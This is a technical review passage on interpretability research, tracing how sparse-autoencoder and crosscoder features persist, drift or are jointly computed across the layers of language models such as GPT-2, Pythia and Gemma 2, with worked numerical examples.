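A concept's direction can change between layers even if the directions of its underlying features stay fixed. Suppose an early layer detects formal vocabulary and writes (1, 0), and a later layer detects formal sentence structure and writes (0, 2). The difference between formal and informal texts lies along (1, 0) after the early layer and along (1, 2) after the later one, and the cosine between these directions is 0.45. Henry suggests a similar but untested explanation, in which several attention heads each add part of the concept. If the parts belong to a single feature, this is joint computation.

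Addition alone can only turn a direction by making the vector longer, so measuring its length can test whether addition explains the turn. If the old part stays in the stream in full and the new parts are perpendicular to it, the cosine between the old and new directions equals the old length divided by the new length. Henry's average cosine of 0.285 would then require the difference between the two groups to grow to about 3.5 times its original length within a zone, which is plausible when the concept is barely present at the start.

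The risk-taking directions are harder to explain by addition alone. Even if "close to chance" means a cosine as high as 0.1, the difference between the two groups would have to grow tenfold in eight layers. At GPT-2 XL's rate, the whole residual stream would grow by only about 40 per cent over that many layers. Unless these models amplify the concept enormously, some layers must be removing part of what earlier layers wrote. Publishing the length of each difference vector alongside the cosines would show how much of the change in direction comes from removal and how much from addition.

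## How can features found separately at each layer be matched?

Estimating a concept's direction at every layer, as Henry did, works only for concepts that a researcher thinks of in advance. Training an SAE at each layer instead produces thousands of unnamed latents. But latent 500 at layer 6 has no special connection to latent 500 at layer 7, because each SAE orders its latents arbitrarily. A researcher therefore has to find which latent at the next layer, if any, matches a given latent before asking whether the feature persists.

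Researchers can match latents from different layers by comparing the directions of their decoder vectors or the texts on which they fire. The two methods can disagree, because a feature's direction may drift across layers while it still fires on the same texts, and different layers may use the same direction for features that fire on different texts. Neither comparison shows whether a feature simply persists from one layer to the next or is computed jointly by several layers.

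### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one pairs

The simplest way to match latents by direction is to pair each one with its nearest neighbour, the latent at the other layer whose decoder vector has the highest cosine similarity with its own. This method is greedy because it matches each latent without regard to the others, so several latents can get the same match. One-to-one matching instead uses every latent in both dictionaries exactly once and chooses the pairs that maximise the sum of the cosine similarities.

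Suppose two layers have three latents each, with the following cosines between them. The rows are latents at the earlier layer and the columns are latents at the later one.

| | General French | Legal French | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal French | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Informal French | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Dates | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

In the forward direction, formal and informal French both have general French as their nearest neighbour, which looks like two features merging, and legal French seems to have no predecessor. In the backward direction, general and legal French both have formal French as their nearest neighbour, which looks like one feature splitting, and informal French seems to have no successor. One-to-one matching pairs formal with legal French and informal with general French, for a total of 2.35 including dates. Pairing formal French with its closest match, general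 French, would leave informal French with legal French and lower the total to 1.90. One-to-one matching can't represent a merger, a split or a new feature, because it gives every latent exactly one partner.

In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) applied one-to-one matching to Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer model from Google. They used SAEs with about 16,000 latents per layer from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection. Their method, SAE Match, minimises the squared distance between paired vectors. For vectors of length 1, this is the same as maximising the cosines, since |a − b|² = 2 − 2a·b.

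SAE Match also accounts for scale, so the decoder vectors don't keep length 1. Each latent in these SAEs stays at zero until its input exceeds a threshold θ. Balagansky and colleagues "fold" this threshold into the weights by dividing the encoder vector and its bias by θ and multiplying the decoder vector by θ. The new threshold is 1, and the SAE's output doesn't change. For example, an activation of 6 on a latent with threshold 2 becomes an activation of 3 on a decoder vector of length 2.

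Every one-to-one assignment includes the same vectors, so their squared lengths add up to the same total each time. Minimising the squared distance between the folded decoder vectors therefore means maximising the sum, over all pairs, of

θ_a × θ_b × cosine(a, b).

In the example, suppose formal and general French have thresholds of 2 and the other latents have thresholds of 1. After folding, pairing formal with general French wins with a score of 4 × 0.90 + 0.30 + 0.70 = 4.6, while the previous winner scores 2 × 0.80 + 2 × 0.85 + 0.70 = 4.0.

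Balagansky and colleagues say folding helps because the residual stream's norm grows with depth and the thresholds grow with it. But doubling every threshold at a layer would double every assignment's total and leave the best assignment unchanged. So for decoder vectors, folding can only help because of differences between latents within a layer. SAE Match also compares encoder vectors and biases, though decoder vectors alone did about as well.

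GPT-4o mini rated the matches by whether published descriptions of the paired latents meant the same thing. Folding improved the ratings. Almost no pairs in the early layers were rated as having the same meaning, and the number began to rise only after layer 10. This may be partly because the SAEs' average number of active latents per token jumps between 59 and 141 over the first six layers, then stays between 69 and 83 until the last. A one-to-one match can't map 141 active latents well onto 59. With SAEs that had more similar counts, the matched latents explained more of the next layer's variance.

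Starting from layer 10, 12 or 20, the descriptions of matched latents stayed noticeably similar for about five layers. Lawson and colleagues, using a multi-layer SAE, found that most latents were active at only one layer for a given token. Both results could hold if feature directions change gradually across layers, because a chain of matches can follow those changes, while a single latent in a multi-layer SAE has a fixed direction. However, the two studies used different models and measures.

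Balagansky and colleagues also tried using their matches to skip a layer. They encoded the stream before it, replaced each latent with its partner, and decoded with the next layer's SAE. After layer 10, this did little harm to the model's predictions. But using the earlier layer's reconstruction, with no matching, worked at least as well. The model can evidently do without one of these layers, so the test provides little evidence about whether the matches are right.

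### Latents that fire together

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) compared features in GPT-2 small by their firing patterns, after finding cosine similarity between decoder vectors less useful on its own. They ran ten million tokens through the model and compared each of the 24,576 latents in one layer's SAE with every latent in the next layer's.

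Their measures include the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two activations rise and fall in exact proportion. They also measured necessity, the share of the later latent's firings at which the earlier one also fires, and sufficiency, the share of the earlier latent's firings at which the later one also fires. They used Jaccard similarity as well, which is the number of tokens on which both latents fire divided by the number on which at least one does.

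The GPT-2 small study counted a latent as passed on if its correlation with some latent at the next layer was at least 0.95. A latent for "panic" has a partner at every step from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. But more than half of latents appear or disappear at each layer, and in the later layers up to 80 per cent do. So latents seem to get harder to match in deeper layers of GPT-2 small, but easier in deeper layers of Gemma 2 2B. The studies used different models, SAEs and matching criteria, any of which could explain either trend.

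Some later latents look like combinations of earlier ones. A layer-2 latent for Estonia almost never fires unless two layer-1 latents also fire, one for places in the Baltic region and one for names of places, especially in Estonia. Balcells and colleagues compare this to an AND gate, but an AND gate would also require the Estonia latent to fire whenever both of the others do. They also find an OR-like pattern, in which a latent for "currently" fires whenever either of two earlier latents does. Other latents seem to specialise. One at layer 2 responds to "evidence" in law, economics and science, and a related latent at layer 4 responds only to evidence in court. Balcells and colleagues give examples of combination and specialisation but don't measure how common either is.

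A latent with no match in the next layer may represent a feature that is still in the residual stream but missing from the next SAE's dictionary. Balcells and colleagues looked for such features in that SAE's reconstruction error, the part of the stream it fails to reconstruct, and found no sign of them along their original directions. They concluded that the features no longer exist, possibly because they have split or merged. This check would miss a feature whose direction had changed or one that the next SAE reconstructs from several latents, because neither would leave an error along the original direction.

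Two latents can also fire together without one causing the other. When the team switched off the earlier latent of a pair, the later one changed more on average in pairs with a high similarity score, but the relationship was weak. Switching off one latent at a time also hides its effect if another latent can do the same job.

### Tracing a latent to its causes

A match between two points in the residual stream can't show what the layer between them contributed. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares each latent with its nearest neighbours in the stream before the layer, the layer's attention output and its MLP output. If only the earlier stream has a close match, the layer probably passed the feature on. If only the attention or MLP output has one, the layer probably created the feature.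 If the earlier stream and one of these outputs both have one, the layer probably modified it.

In Gemma 2 2B, they then sorted latents by which of these matches were active on the same token. Up to about layer 5, the origin of many latents was unclear. From layer 16 the share of latents coming only from the stream grew, and after layer 18 the share coming only from the MLP fell. Both trends suggest that the last layers create fewer new features.

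They tested the links by removing a latent's match from the activations and checking whether the latent switched off. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing one chosen at random from the five closest, so ranking matches by cosine similarity gives information about which ones causally affect the latent. If a latent had several active matches, removing just one had less effect.

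Laptev and colleagues also used the chains for steering. They picked ten latents about physics, followed each through the layers, and kept the latents along the way whose meaning stayed relevant. They suppressed these while the model continued a sentence about theoretical physics, then scored the text for coherence and for avoiding scientific topics. Suppressing latents at every layer up to a chosen one worked better than suppressing them at a single layer, and was less sensitive to the strength of the intervention. Promoting a topic at many layers made it more prominent but could make the text less coherent. These results don't require the latents to be one feature, since the researchers selected them for their topic, and removing related material in many places should weaken a topic even if the latents represent different features.

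Matching by cosine similarity may also miss many causal links. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) looked for triples in which a latent in the residual stream after layer 7 of Pythia-160M and a latent in layer 8's MLP output together predict a latent in the residual stream after layer 8. They removed the MLP latent's contribution and called the effect strong if the predicted latent changed by at least two of its standard deviations. The effect was strong in 38,125 of 262,735 triples, or 14.5 per cent.

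In 88 per cent of these strong cases, neither source had a cosine of 0.7 or more with the target. Even a cutoff of 0.4 would have missed 62 per cent of them. But when the MLP latent and the target did have a cosine of at least 0.7, the effect was strong 70 per cent of the time. The pattern was weaker in a partial test on Gemma 3 4B, where both cosines were below 0.7 in 54 per cent of the strong cases and below 0.4 in 19 per cent.

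Droste and colleagues conclude that cosines alone don't recover most strong transitions. This is a serious problem for tracing a computation, but matters less for finding persistent features. When a layer computes a new feature from two others, we have no reason to expect the new feature to point in the same direction as either of them. The 38,125 cases also aren't independent, because the same MLP latent can appear in many triples with different partners from the residual stream.

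### How well do two dictionaries of the same layer match?

Features can match imperfectly between layers even when the model hasn't changed anything. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same layer with the same data in the same order, and varied only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They matched the latents one-to-one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

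Two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M shared only 42 per cent of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Nearest-neighbour matching gave almost the same results, so the disagreement in the French example seems to be rare between dictionaries of the same layer. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

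The match rate between two layers is evidence that their features differ only if it is well below the rate for two dictionaries of the same layer. For SAEs like the Pythia ones, that baseline would be only 42 per cent. If a study with such SAEs matched 40 per cent of latents between neighbouring layers, the result would be compatible with almost no change in the model's features from one layer to the next.

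The same-layer baseline has to use the same kind of SAE, measure and threshold as the cross-layer comparison. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow and rises with longer training. Overlap also depends on how the SAE enforces sparsity. Earlier studies of smaller GPT-2 dictionaries reported that over 90 per cent of latents were shared. We therefore can't use the 42 per cent figure to correct Balcells and colleagues' results. Neither they nor Balagansky and colleagues report a same-layer baseline.

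Latents at two layers may also match because their SAEs started training with identical directions, rather than because of anything in the model. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, and they think SAE Match's positive results probably depend on this. Laptev and colleagues also took most of their SAEs from Gemma Scope. Shi and colleagues point to SAEs that score close to fully trained ones on several evaluations even though their directions barely move from their random starting values.

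However, the shared seed is unlikely to explain all the matches. Balagansky and colleagues also paired latents by their index in the dictionary, without searching for the best partner, and the paired weights were far apart. If the matches came only from the starting weights, latent 500 at one layer should have resembled latent 500 at the next.

Feature splitting causes a different error. A larger SAE may replace one general latent with several specific ones, and SAEs at neighbouring layers may divide the same feature differently. Suppose a French latent fires on 100 tokens, and the next layer's SAE has one latent that fires on 60 of those tokens and another that fires on the remaining 40. If French is rare and every firing is equally strong, their correlations with the original latent are about 0.77 and 0.63. Both fall below a matching threshold of 0.95, so French appears to vanish and two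 new features appear to replace it, although the residual stream may not have changed.

In the "evidence" example, both new latents have a necessity of 1, because neither fires without the old one, and their sufficiencies of 0.6 and 0.4 add up to 1. We would expect these numbers if the dictionary had split one feature in two, but also if the model had really developed two specialised features. One test would be to train more SAEs at layer 4, with other seeds and sizes. If some of them learned a general "evidence" latent, the apparent specialisation would probably be a product of the dictionary.

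A shared mean direction can inflate the cosines between decoder vectors. An SAE's bias should absorb the average activation, but some of that average can end up in the decoder vectors. If two otherwise unrelated vectors of length 1 each have a component of 0.6 along the mean, their cosine is 0.36, ten times the standard deviation of the cosine between random directions in GPT-2 small. Recomputing the cosines with the mean direction removed would reveal such false matches. The Pearson correlation already subtracts each latent's average activation.

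The choice of threshold matters too, because a nearest-neighbour search always returns a partner. The best of 16,000 random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.08 by chance. A cosine of 0.7 is far above that, and it was also a natural dividing line for Paulo and Belrose, whose matches formed one group with high cosines and another with low ones. Balcells and colleagues arrived at a correlation of 0.95 by reading descriptions of paired latents and adjusting the threshold until the pairs seemed equivalent. GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions and made mistakes, such as describing one latent as responding to a geographical location when it responds to the letters "ria". Errors like this make equivalent latents look different, which would raise the threshold and reduce the number of features counted as persistent.

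### Training latents to predict the next layer's

If many dictionaries can describe the same layer, a researcher can look for ones whose latents match the next layer's. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) train dictionaries to do this in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*. At each layer, an encoder turns the residual stream into a few active latents, and a decoder uses them to predict the stream after that layer.

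Training has two phases. In the first, up to 64 latents may be active, and the decoder learns to predict the next layer's full activation vector. In the second, only 32 may be active, and training goes backward from the last layer, where the latents are trained to reproduce the model's output probabilities. At each earlier layer, the predicted activation vector passes through the next layer's encoder, which is already trained and now fixed. Training minimises the squared difference between the resulting latents and those the encoder produces from the real activation vector.

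Kaneko and colleagues tested the method on eight models, from GPT-2 small to Gemma 2 2B. They measured the strength of the link between two latents by multiplying the first's decoder vector by the second's encoder vector. In GPT-2 Large, a latent's five strongest links accounted for 55 per cent of its total link strength, compared with 23 per cent for ordinary SAEs. By following the strongest links, they traced a latent for praise from layer 14 to layer 17. They also found that a latent for speech split in two and that latents for attributing statements to speakers merged. A language model classified 72 per cent of 50 linked pairs as expressing the same concept, compared with 2 per cent of random pairs.

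Some of this agreement arises because the residual stream changes slowly between layers. One control treated the next layer's stream as identical to the current one. With this control, the latents' inputs at one layer explained 32 per cent of the variance in those at the next, averaged over the eight models, compared with 59 per cent for the trained method. Another control learned a direct map from one layer's latents to the next's, without decoding back into the stream. Its links were even more concentrated, but it explained only 31 per cent of the variance, so concentrated links alone are a poor sign of a real correspondence.

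The method can't measure how often a model's features persist across layers, because it rewards dictionaries in which features appear to persist. Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and rely more on interventions. When overall disturbance to the output was held equal, their latents steered sentiment or truthfulness better than seven alternatives in 15 of 16 comparisons. This makes the latents useful for controlling a model, but linked latents could steer well without being the same feature.

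In another comparison on GPT-2 Large, more relevant to failed matches, Kaneko and colleagues trained a second set of dictionaries from the same starting point and for just as long, but had them keep predicting the next layer's full activations instead of its latents. These dictionaries left 13.7 per cent of the variance unexplained and the sparse-to-sparse ones left 14.2 per cent, so both fit the model about equally well. Yet the five strongest links held only 31 per cent of the total in one set and 55 per cent in the other. So even in the same model, how neatly latents line up across layers depends heavily on how researchers train the dictionaries.

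## What do dictionaries trained on all layers at once find?

Training one dictionary on all layers at once avoids having to match separate dictionaries afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues did this with the crosscoder, in which each latent has a single activation per token but a separate decoder vector for every layer, so the same latent can have a different direction in each layer. They asked readers to treat their note like results presented at a lab meeting, and parts of it still seem to lack independent confirmation.

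### One activation, many directions

Let x(ℓ) be the residual stream after layer ℓ at one token, in a model with L layers. Latent i has an encoder vector eᵢ(ℓ) and a decoder vector dᵢ(ℓ) for each layer. The encoder adds up what it reads at all the layers before applying the ReLU:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ(1) · x(1) + eᵢ(2) · x(2) + … + eᵢ(L) · x(L) + bᵢ).

The same activations then rebuild the stream at every layer, using that layer's decoder vectors:

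x̂(ℓ) = b(ℓ) + f₁d₁(ℓ) + f₂d₂(ℓ) + ….

Training minimises

Σ |x(ℓ) − x̂(ℓ)|² + λ Σ fᵢ (|dᵢ(1)| + |dᵢ(2)| + … + |dᵢ(L)|),

where the first sum runs over layers, the second runs over latents, and λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. With only one layer, this is an ordinary SAE.

In the three-layer toy model, a crosscoder could represent French with one latent under either persistence or drift. Its decoder vectors would be (1, 0) at every layer under persistence, and (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.28, 0.96) under drift. Direction reuse would require three latents, because French, code and dates occur in different texts. A dictionary with fixed directions, like the multi-layer SAE, would split the drifting feature and merge the three features that share a direction. But the crosscoder can't distinguish joint computation from amplification, because both would give decoder vectors of (0.3, 0),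 (0.6, 0) and (1, 0).

The decoder vectors are also the same for every token. If a latent's activation doubles, its contribution doubles at every layer, so one latent can't represent a feature that starts at layer 2 in one text and at layer 5 in another. The encoder reads all the layers, so activations late in the model help determine the crosscoder's reconstruction of early ones. Lindsey and colleagues therefore call this version "acausal".

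### Why the penalty adds up the norms

The penalty multiplies each latent's activation by the sum of its decoder norms. A more obvious choice might be to join the decoder vectors into one long vector and use its length, the joint L2 norm. The two choices treat a latent spread over four layers very differently from one confined to a single layer:

| Decoder norms at four layers | Sum of norms | Joint L2 norm |
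|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2 |
| 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | √4 = 2 |

Lindsey and colleagues prefer the sum partly because it allows a fair comparison with separate SAEs. If four SAEs each represent the same feature with a decoder vector of length 1, their total penalty is 4 times the activation. A crosscoder latent with norms 1, 1, 1, 1 has the same penalty under the sum, but only half as much under the joint norm. With the joint norm, a crosscoder could therefore outperform the SAEs merely because it is penalized less for representing the same feature at several layers.

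The sum is also better at revealing latents that belong to particular layers. Suppose a feature of constant strength contributes c to the stream at some layer, and the latent contributes m. With the sum, that layer adds

(m − c)² + λm

to the loss. This is smallest at m = c − λ/2, or at m = 0 if c is less than λ/2. For λ = 0.4, true strengths of 1, 0.5 and 0.15 at three layers become 0.8, 0.3 and 0. The joint norm instead shrinks all three in the same proportion, to about 0.82, 0.41 and 0.12, so it never sets a weak layer to exactly zero.

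This sharpening also makes the latent seem absent from a layer where the feature is only weak. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* found a similar problem in crosscoders trained on two models, the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, instead of on several layers. The sparsity penalty could make a concept look unique to the chat model when both models had it. Limiting the number of active latents, instead of penalising their norms, largely fixed this. If the same bias operates between layers, the penalty favours latents that seem confined to one layer, so they are weaker evidence of how many layers a feature spans than latents that extend over many.

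The joint norm gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of latents active across the whole model, but Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their experiments.

### One crosscoder against 18 autoencoders

For their main test, they trained one crosscoder on the residual stream at all 18 layers of a model, and a separate SAE on each layer. They used the same penalty strength for both and searched for the best dictionary size and training length for each compute budget.

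A crosscoder latent takes more computation to train than an SAE latent because it has an encoder and a decoder vector at all 18 layers. A crosscoder with 10,000 latents takes as much computation per training step as 18 SAEs with 10,000 latents each, or 180,000 latents in total. Comparing crosscoders with SAEs at equal size is therefore very different from comparing them at equal compute.

With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss than the SAEs. But at large budgets it needed about twice as much training compute to reach the same loss. If both trained for the same number of steps, this difference in compute implies that the crosscoder matched the SAEs' loss with about a ninth as many latents. An outside reader's informal notes, *Crosscoder*, put the advantage at about eight times.

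The loss understates how much simpler the crosscoder's description is. If a feature for French persists through all 18 layers, the SAEs use 18 latents for it and the crosscoder uses one, but both incur the same penalty because the penalty sums the norms at every layer. Merging the duplicates lowers the loss only by freeing latents for other features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore also counted the latents active on a token across the whole model. The crosscoder had far fewer, by a factor of 15 to 40 according to the same informal notes. Merging duplicates could explain a factor of at most 18 in this model, so anything above that would need another explanation, such as a different balance between error and sparsity.

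These results show that the layers share a great deal of structure, but not that several layers compute features together, because a model in which every feature persisted across layers would also favour the crosscoder. In principle, a researcher could get the same simplification by clustering SAE latents that fire together. Lindsey and colleagues expected this to be difficult because SAE training is partly random, and Paulo and Belrose's results from different seeds support that.

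Later work supports the finding about compute. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on eight points in the middle layers of four models, and compared them with SAEs trained on single layers under the same settings. The crosscoders' squared error was about 20 per cent higher in GPT-2 small and about twice as high in Gemma 2 2B, with the two Pythia models in between. The comparison used roughly equal compute, but the SAEs had eight times as many latents in total, so it doesn't contradict the crosscoder's advantage at equal size. The evidence for that advantage still seems to come from the original experiment.

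### How many layers does a latent cover?

Lindsey and colleagues plotted the decoder norms of 50 randomly chosen latents against depth to see in which layers the latents were strong, scaling each latent's largest norm to 1. Most latents peaked at one layer and were weaker before and after it. The norms of some fell suddenly, but many fell gradually and remained substantial across most or all of the model's layers.

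Lindsey and colleagues considered two explanations for this gradual build-up, joint computation and amplification, but averaging over texts could also produce it. Suppose a feature appears abruptly at layer 5 in half of the texts and at layer 9 in the other half, always at strength 1. If one latent represents both cases, the best-fitting decoder norm at layers 5 to 8 is about 0.5, even though the feature is never at half strength in any text. Yun and colleagues' example of "left", and the variation between tokens that Lawson and colleagues found, make this a real possibility. A researcher could check by measuring the feature's strength at each layer for individual tokens, instead of relying on the decoder norms.

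Demou and colleagues also found that norms are spread over many layers. They divided the sum of a latent's decoder norms by the largest of them. The latents in the table above would score 4 and 1, and the maximum for eight layers is 8. In Pythia-410M, the average was above 7.

This spread is even wider than the peaked profiles in the original note would suggest, and two differences in method could explain it. Demou and colleagues covered only the middle of each model, where we would expect the layers to be more alike. They also limited the number of active latents instead of penalising norms, so nothing pushed a weak layer's norm to zero. Their study gives a more basic reason to doubt that norms measure spread, since most of these latents' activations depended on only one or two layers.

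Lindsey and colleagues also looked for common profiles across models of different sizes. They trained one crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models, which gave every latent 30 decoder norms. They approximated each latent's set of norms as a weighted sum of four shared profiles. One profile covered the early layers of all three models, and another covered the late layers of all three. The other two covered the middle layers, one for the smallest model and one for the two larger models. They took this as a hint that larger models develop new kinds of representation in their middle layers, but had not yet examined the latents involved.

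### Do the directions stay the same?

The decoder vectors also show how a latent's direction changes with depth. Lindsey and colleagues chose three latents to illustrate the wide range of behaviour they found. One kept a fairly stable direction wherever it was strong, another turned at about the same rate as its norm faded, and a third stayed strong throughout the model while its direction changed rapidly. They also examined 36 latents chosen at random. Most had directions that were far more stable than chance but still drifted substantially, even between layers where the latents' norms were high.

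They concluded that the model doesn't just pass these features along. Henry and Kocielnik and colleagues estimated directions for concepts chosen in advance and also found that directions change with depth, so the evidence for drift doesn't come only from crosscoders.

A steady norm in these plots doesn't prove that the model erases a feature's old direction, because the norms are relative to the residual stream, which grows across layers. If the stream doubled in length, the model could turn a feature to a cosine of 0.5 with its old direction by addition alone, but a cosine of 0.2 would require fivefold growth. Erasure is therefore a more likely explanation for latents that turn sharply within a few layers than for those that turn slowly over the whole model.

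Some of the apparent drift may also come from separate features that occur together. Suppose layer 1 writes (1, 0) for French and, as a result, layer 3 adds (0, 1) for "the next word will be French". If the two always occur in the same texts, a crosscoder can save a latent by combining them into one, with decoder vectors of (1, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) at layers 1, 2 and 3. The cosine between the first and last vectors is 0.71, although the direction for French hasn't changed. Yun and colleagues' shared dictionary avoids this error by using a single direction for each feature at every layer, but it can't track features that do change direction.

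### Before and after an MLP

MLPs are an obvious possible cause of drift. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream just before an MLP and on the output that the MLP adds to it. The encoder read only the stream, while the decoder reconstructed both. A transcoder also reads the MLP's input, but it reconstructs only the output.

For each latent, they compared the norms of its two decoder vectors. The latents fell into three clear groups:

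- Latents with almost all their norm before the MLP represent features that the MLP doesn't write.
- Latents with almost all their norm in the output represent features that the MLP newly computes.
- Latents with substantial norms in both represent features that are already in the stream and that the MLP writes again.

Because the encoder reads only the MLP's input, the researchers could trace how existing features give rise to a new one. For each existing latent, they multiplied its activation by the dot product of its decoder vector and the new latent's encoder vector. One new latent fired on words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs were latents for the individual words in particular contexts. The researchers often saw latents for specific instances feed into one for a more abstract concept, but they reported this only as an informal observation.

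The shared group is the most relevant to drift. For latents with between 30 and 70 per cent of their norm in the MLP's output, Lindsey and colleagues compared each latent's direction before the MLP with its direction in the output. The similarity was positive on average, but low and highly variable. They suggested that MLPs relay many features without changing them nonlinearly, but in a different direction.

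The positive average cosine means that, on average, the MLP adds to the old direction instead of cancelling it. If it writes a vector half as long as the existing one and with a cosine of 0.2 to it, their sum points about 24 degrees away from the existing vector and is about 20 per cent longer. In the toy model with drift, by contrast, what layer 2 writes has a cosine of −0.32 with the old direction. For a typical shared latent, this experiment therefore fits turning by addition better than the toy model's constant-length drift. If a feature's old direction disappears, either some other component removes it or the feature is an exception to the average.

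We would also expect to find cross-layer superposition in the shared group, since there an MLP writes features that something earlier has already written. But the crosscoder can't rule out amplification here either, because it uses a single activation for both decoder vectors, so the two contributions are always proportional.

The sparsity penalty may partly explain the gaps between the groups. Lindsey and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet before and after fine-tuning. Between four and five thousand of the million latents were specific to each version. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* repeated this comparison of norms with Gemma 2 2B, but the later work on sparsity artefacts found that some latents of this kind only appear to be specific to one model. The same penalty could have moved some shared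 latents into the two outer groups in the MLP experiment. That experiment seems to have no published replication.

### Restricting where latents read and write

A crosscoder would need less compute if each latent covered only a few layers. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by giving each latent a window of K adjacent layers to read from and write to. K = 1 gives a set of separate SAEs, and K = 18 would give the full crosscoder for the 18-layer model. The loss improved fairly steadily as the window grew, with no obvious best size. If most features spanned about four layers, it should have improved quickly up to K = 4 and then leveled off. A windowed crosscoder performed about as well as a smaller full one trained with the same compute. These results agree with the varied norm profiles and suggest that there is no typical number of layers for a latent to cover.

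They also tried a "weakly causal" version, in which each latent reads at one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones. It needed three to four times as many latents as the full crosscoder to perform as well. With the same compute, it did slightly better than the full crosscoder and slightly worse than the SAEs. The researchers thought it might outperform the SAEs if a more efficient implementation skipped inactive latents.

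Features that build up over several layers could account for some of the extra latents. Suppose three layers detect different evidence for French. A latent that reads only after layer 1 can't measure how much the other two will add, so the dictionary needs more latents at layers 2 and 3 to represent the difference. But it would also need extra latents if attention brought in new information between the layers, or if a feature formed at different depths in different texts. The full crosscoder also has the advantage of combining readings of a noisy feature from many layers.

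Reading at one layer and writing to many requires a lot of parameters in deep models. With the same number of latents at each of 18 layers, a weakly causal crosscoder has 171 sets of decoder vectors, compared with 18 for separate SAEs. *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025), which describes Google's open dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models, notes that the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. The weakly causal crosscoders in Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* cover only four layers of the residual stream.

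The cross-layer transcoder is a strictly causal version whose latents read the stream at one layer and predict the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined two open cross-layer transcoders, for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. Latents whose encoder vectors didn't line up with a single neuron generally had more than 80 per cent of their decoder norm at later layers. In the late layers, a separate group of latents that did line up with neurons had only about half of their norm there. So latents also spread widely when they predict what each MLP writes instead of the running total in the stream. Simple persistence therefore can't explain this spread, but amplification still could.

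## Do features that appear to span many layers really depend on many layers?

Decoder norms show at which layers a crosscoder latent helps reconstruct the activations. They don't show which layers it reads from, because that depends on its encoder vectors, which training adjusts separately. Barez and colleagues give the usual interpretation, that crosscoders distinguish features that persist unchanged from those that later computation modifies. Demou and colleagues also examined the encoder and concluded that standard crosscoders largely fail to find features that span layers.

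### Where a latent writes and where it reads

Demou and colleagues measured both sides on a scale from 1 to the number of layers, L. Norm coherence, described above, is the sum of a latent's decoder norms divided by the largest of them.

Functional coherence uses the latent's sensitivity to each layer. To find it, they replace layer ℓ's activations with zeros in the crosscoder's input and leave the other layers alone. If the latent's activation on a token is f with the full input and f₋ℓ with layer ℓ zeroed, its sensitivity to that layer is

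S(ℓ) = average over tokens of |f − f₋ℓ| / f,

and its functional coherence is

(S(1) + S(2) + … + S(L)) / (the largest of these sensitivities).

The language model itself runs normally, and only the crosscoder receives the altered input. The average makes sense only over tokens on which the latent is active. The published formula adds 10⁻⁸ to f to avoid dividing by zero, so if inactive tokens were included, a single one on which zeroing switched the latent on would dominate the average.

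Suppose a latent covers eight layers and has a decoder norm of 1 at each. Its norm coherence is 8/1 = 8, the maximum. Suppose also that zeroing one layer changes the latent's activation by 90 per cent, zeroing another changes it by 50 per cent, and zeroing any of the other six changes it by 10 per cent. Its functional coherence is then (0.9 + 0.5 + 6 × 0.1)/0.9, or about 2.2. The latent therefore spans all eight layers by the first measure but depends mostly on two of them by the second.

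Standard crosscoders show the same gap. Demou and colleagues show these distributions only for Pythia-410M, where the latents averaged above 7 on norm coherence but only about 2 on functional coherence. They take the second average to mean that a typical latent carries information from one or two layers, but a score of 2.2 could also come from one layer with a sensitivity of 0.9 and seven with 0.16 each.

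### Tying the layers together

Demou and colleagues blame two properties of the standard crosscoder. A latent's weights at one layer have no connection to its weights at another, and the training objective does not discourage a latent from relying on a single layer. Their modified crosscoder, the fmxcoder (factorised masked crosscoder), changes both.

The factorisation builds every weight from shared parts. The encoder weight that connects dimension j of layer ℓ to latent i is

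trace(Aⱼ Bᵢ Cℓ),

the sum of the diagonal entries of a product of three small matrices, one for the dimension, one for the latent and one for the layer. The decoder has the same structure. Each latent has only one matrix Bᵢ in the encoder, so any change to it alters the latent's encoder weights at all eight layers at once.

The second change is to mask layers at random during training. On each token, each layer's activations have a 5 per cent chance of being set to zero in the encoder's input, independently of the other layers. With eight layers, about a third of tokens have at least one layer masked. The crosscoder still has to reconstruct the original activations at every layer, including the masked ones.

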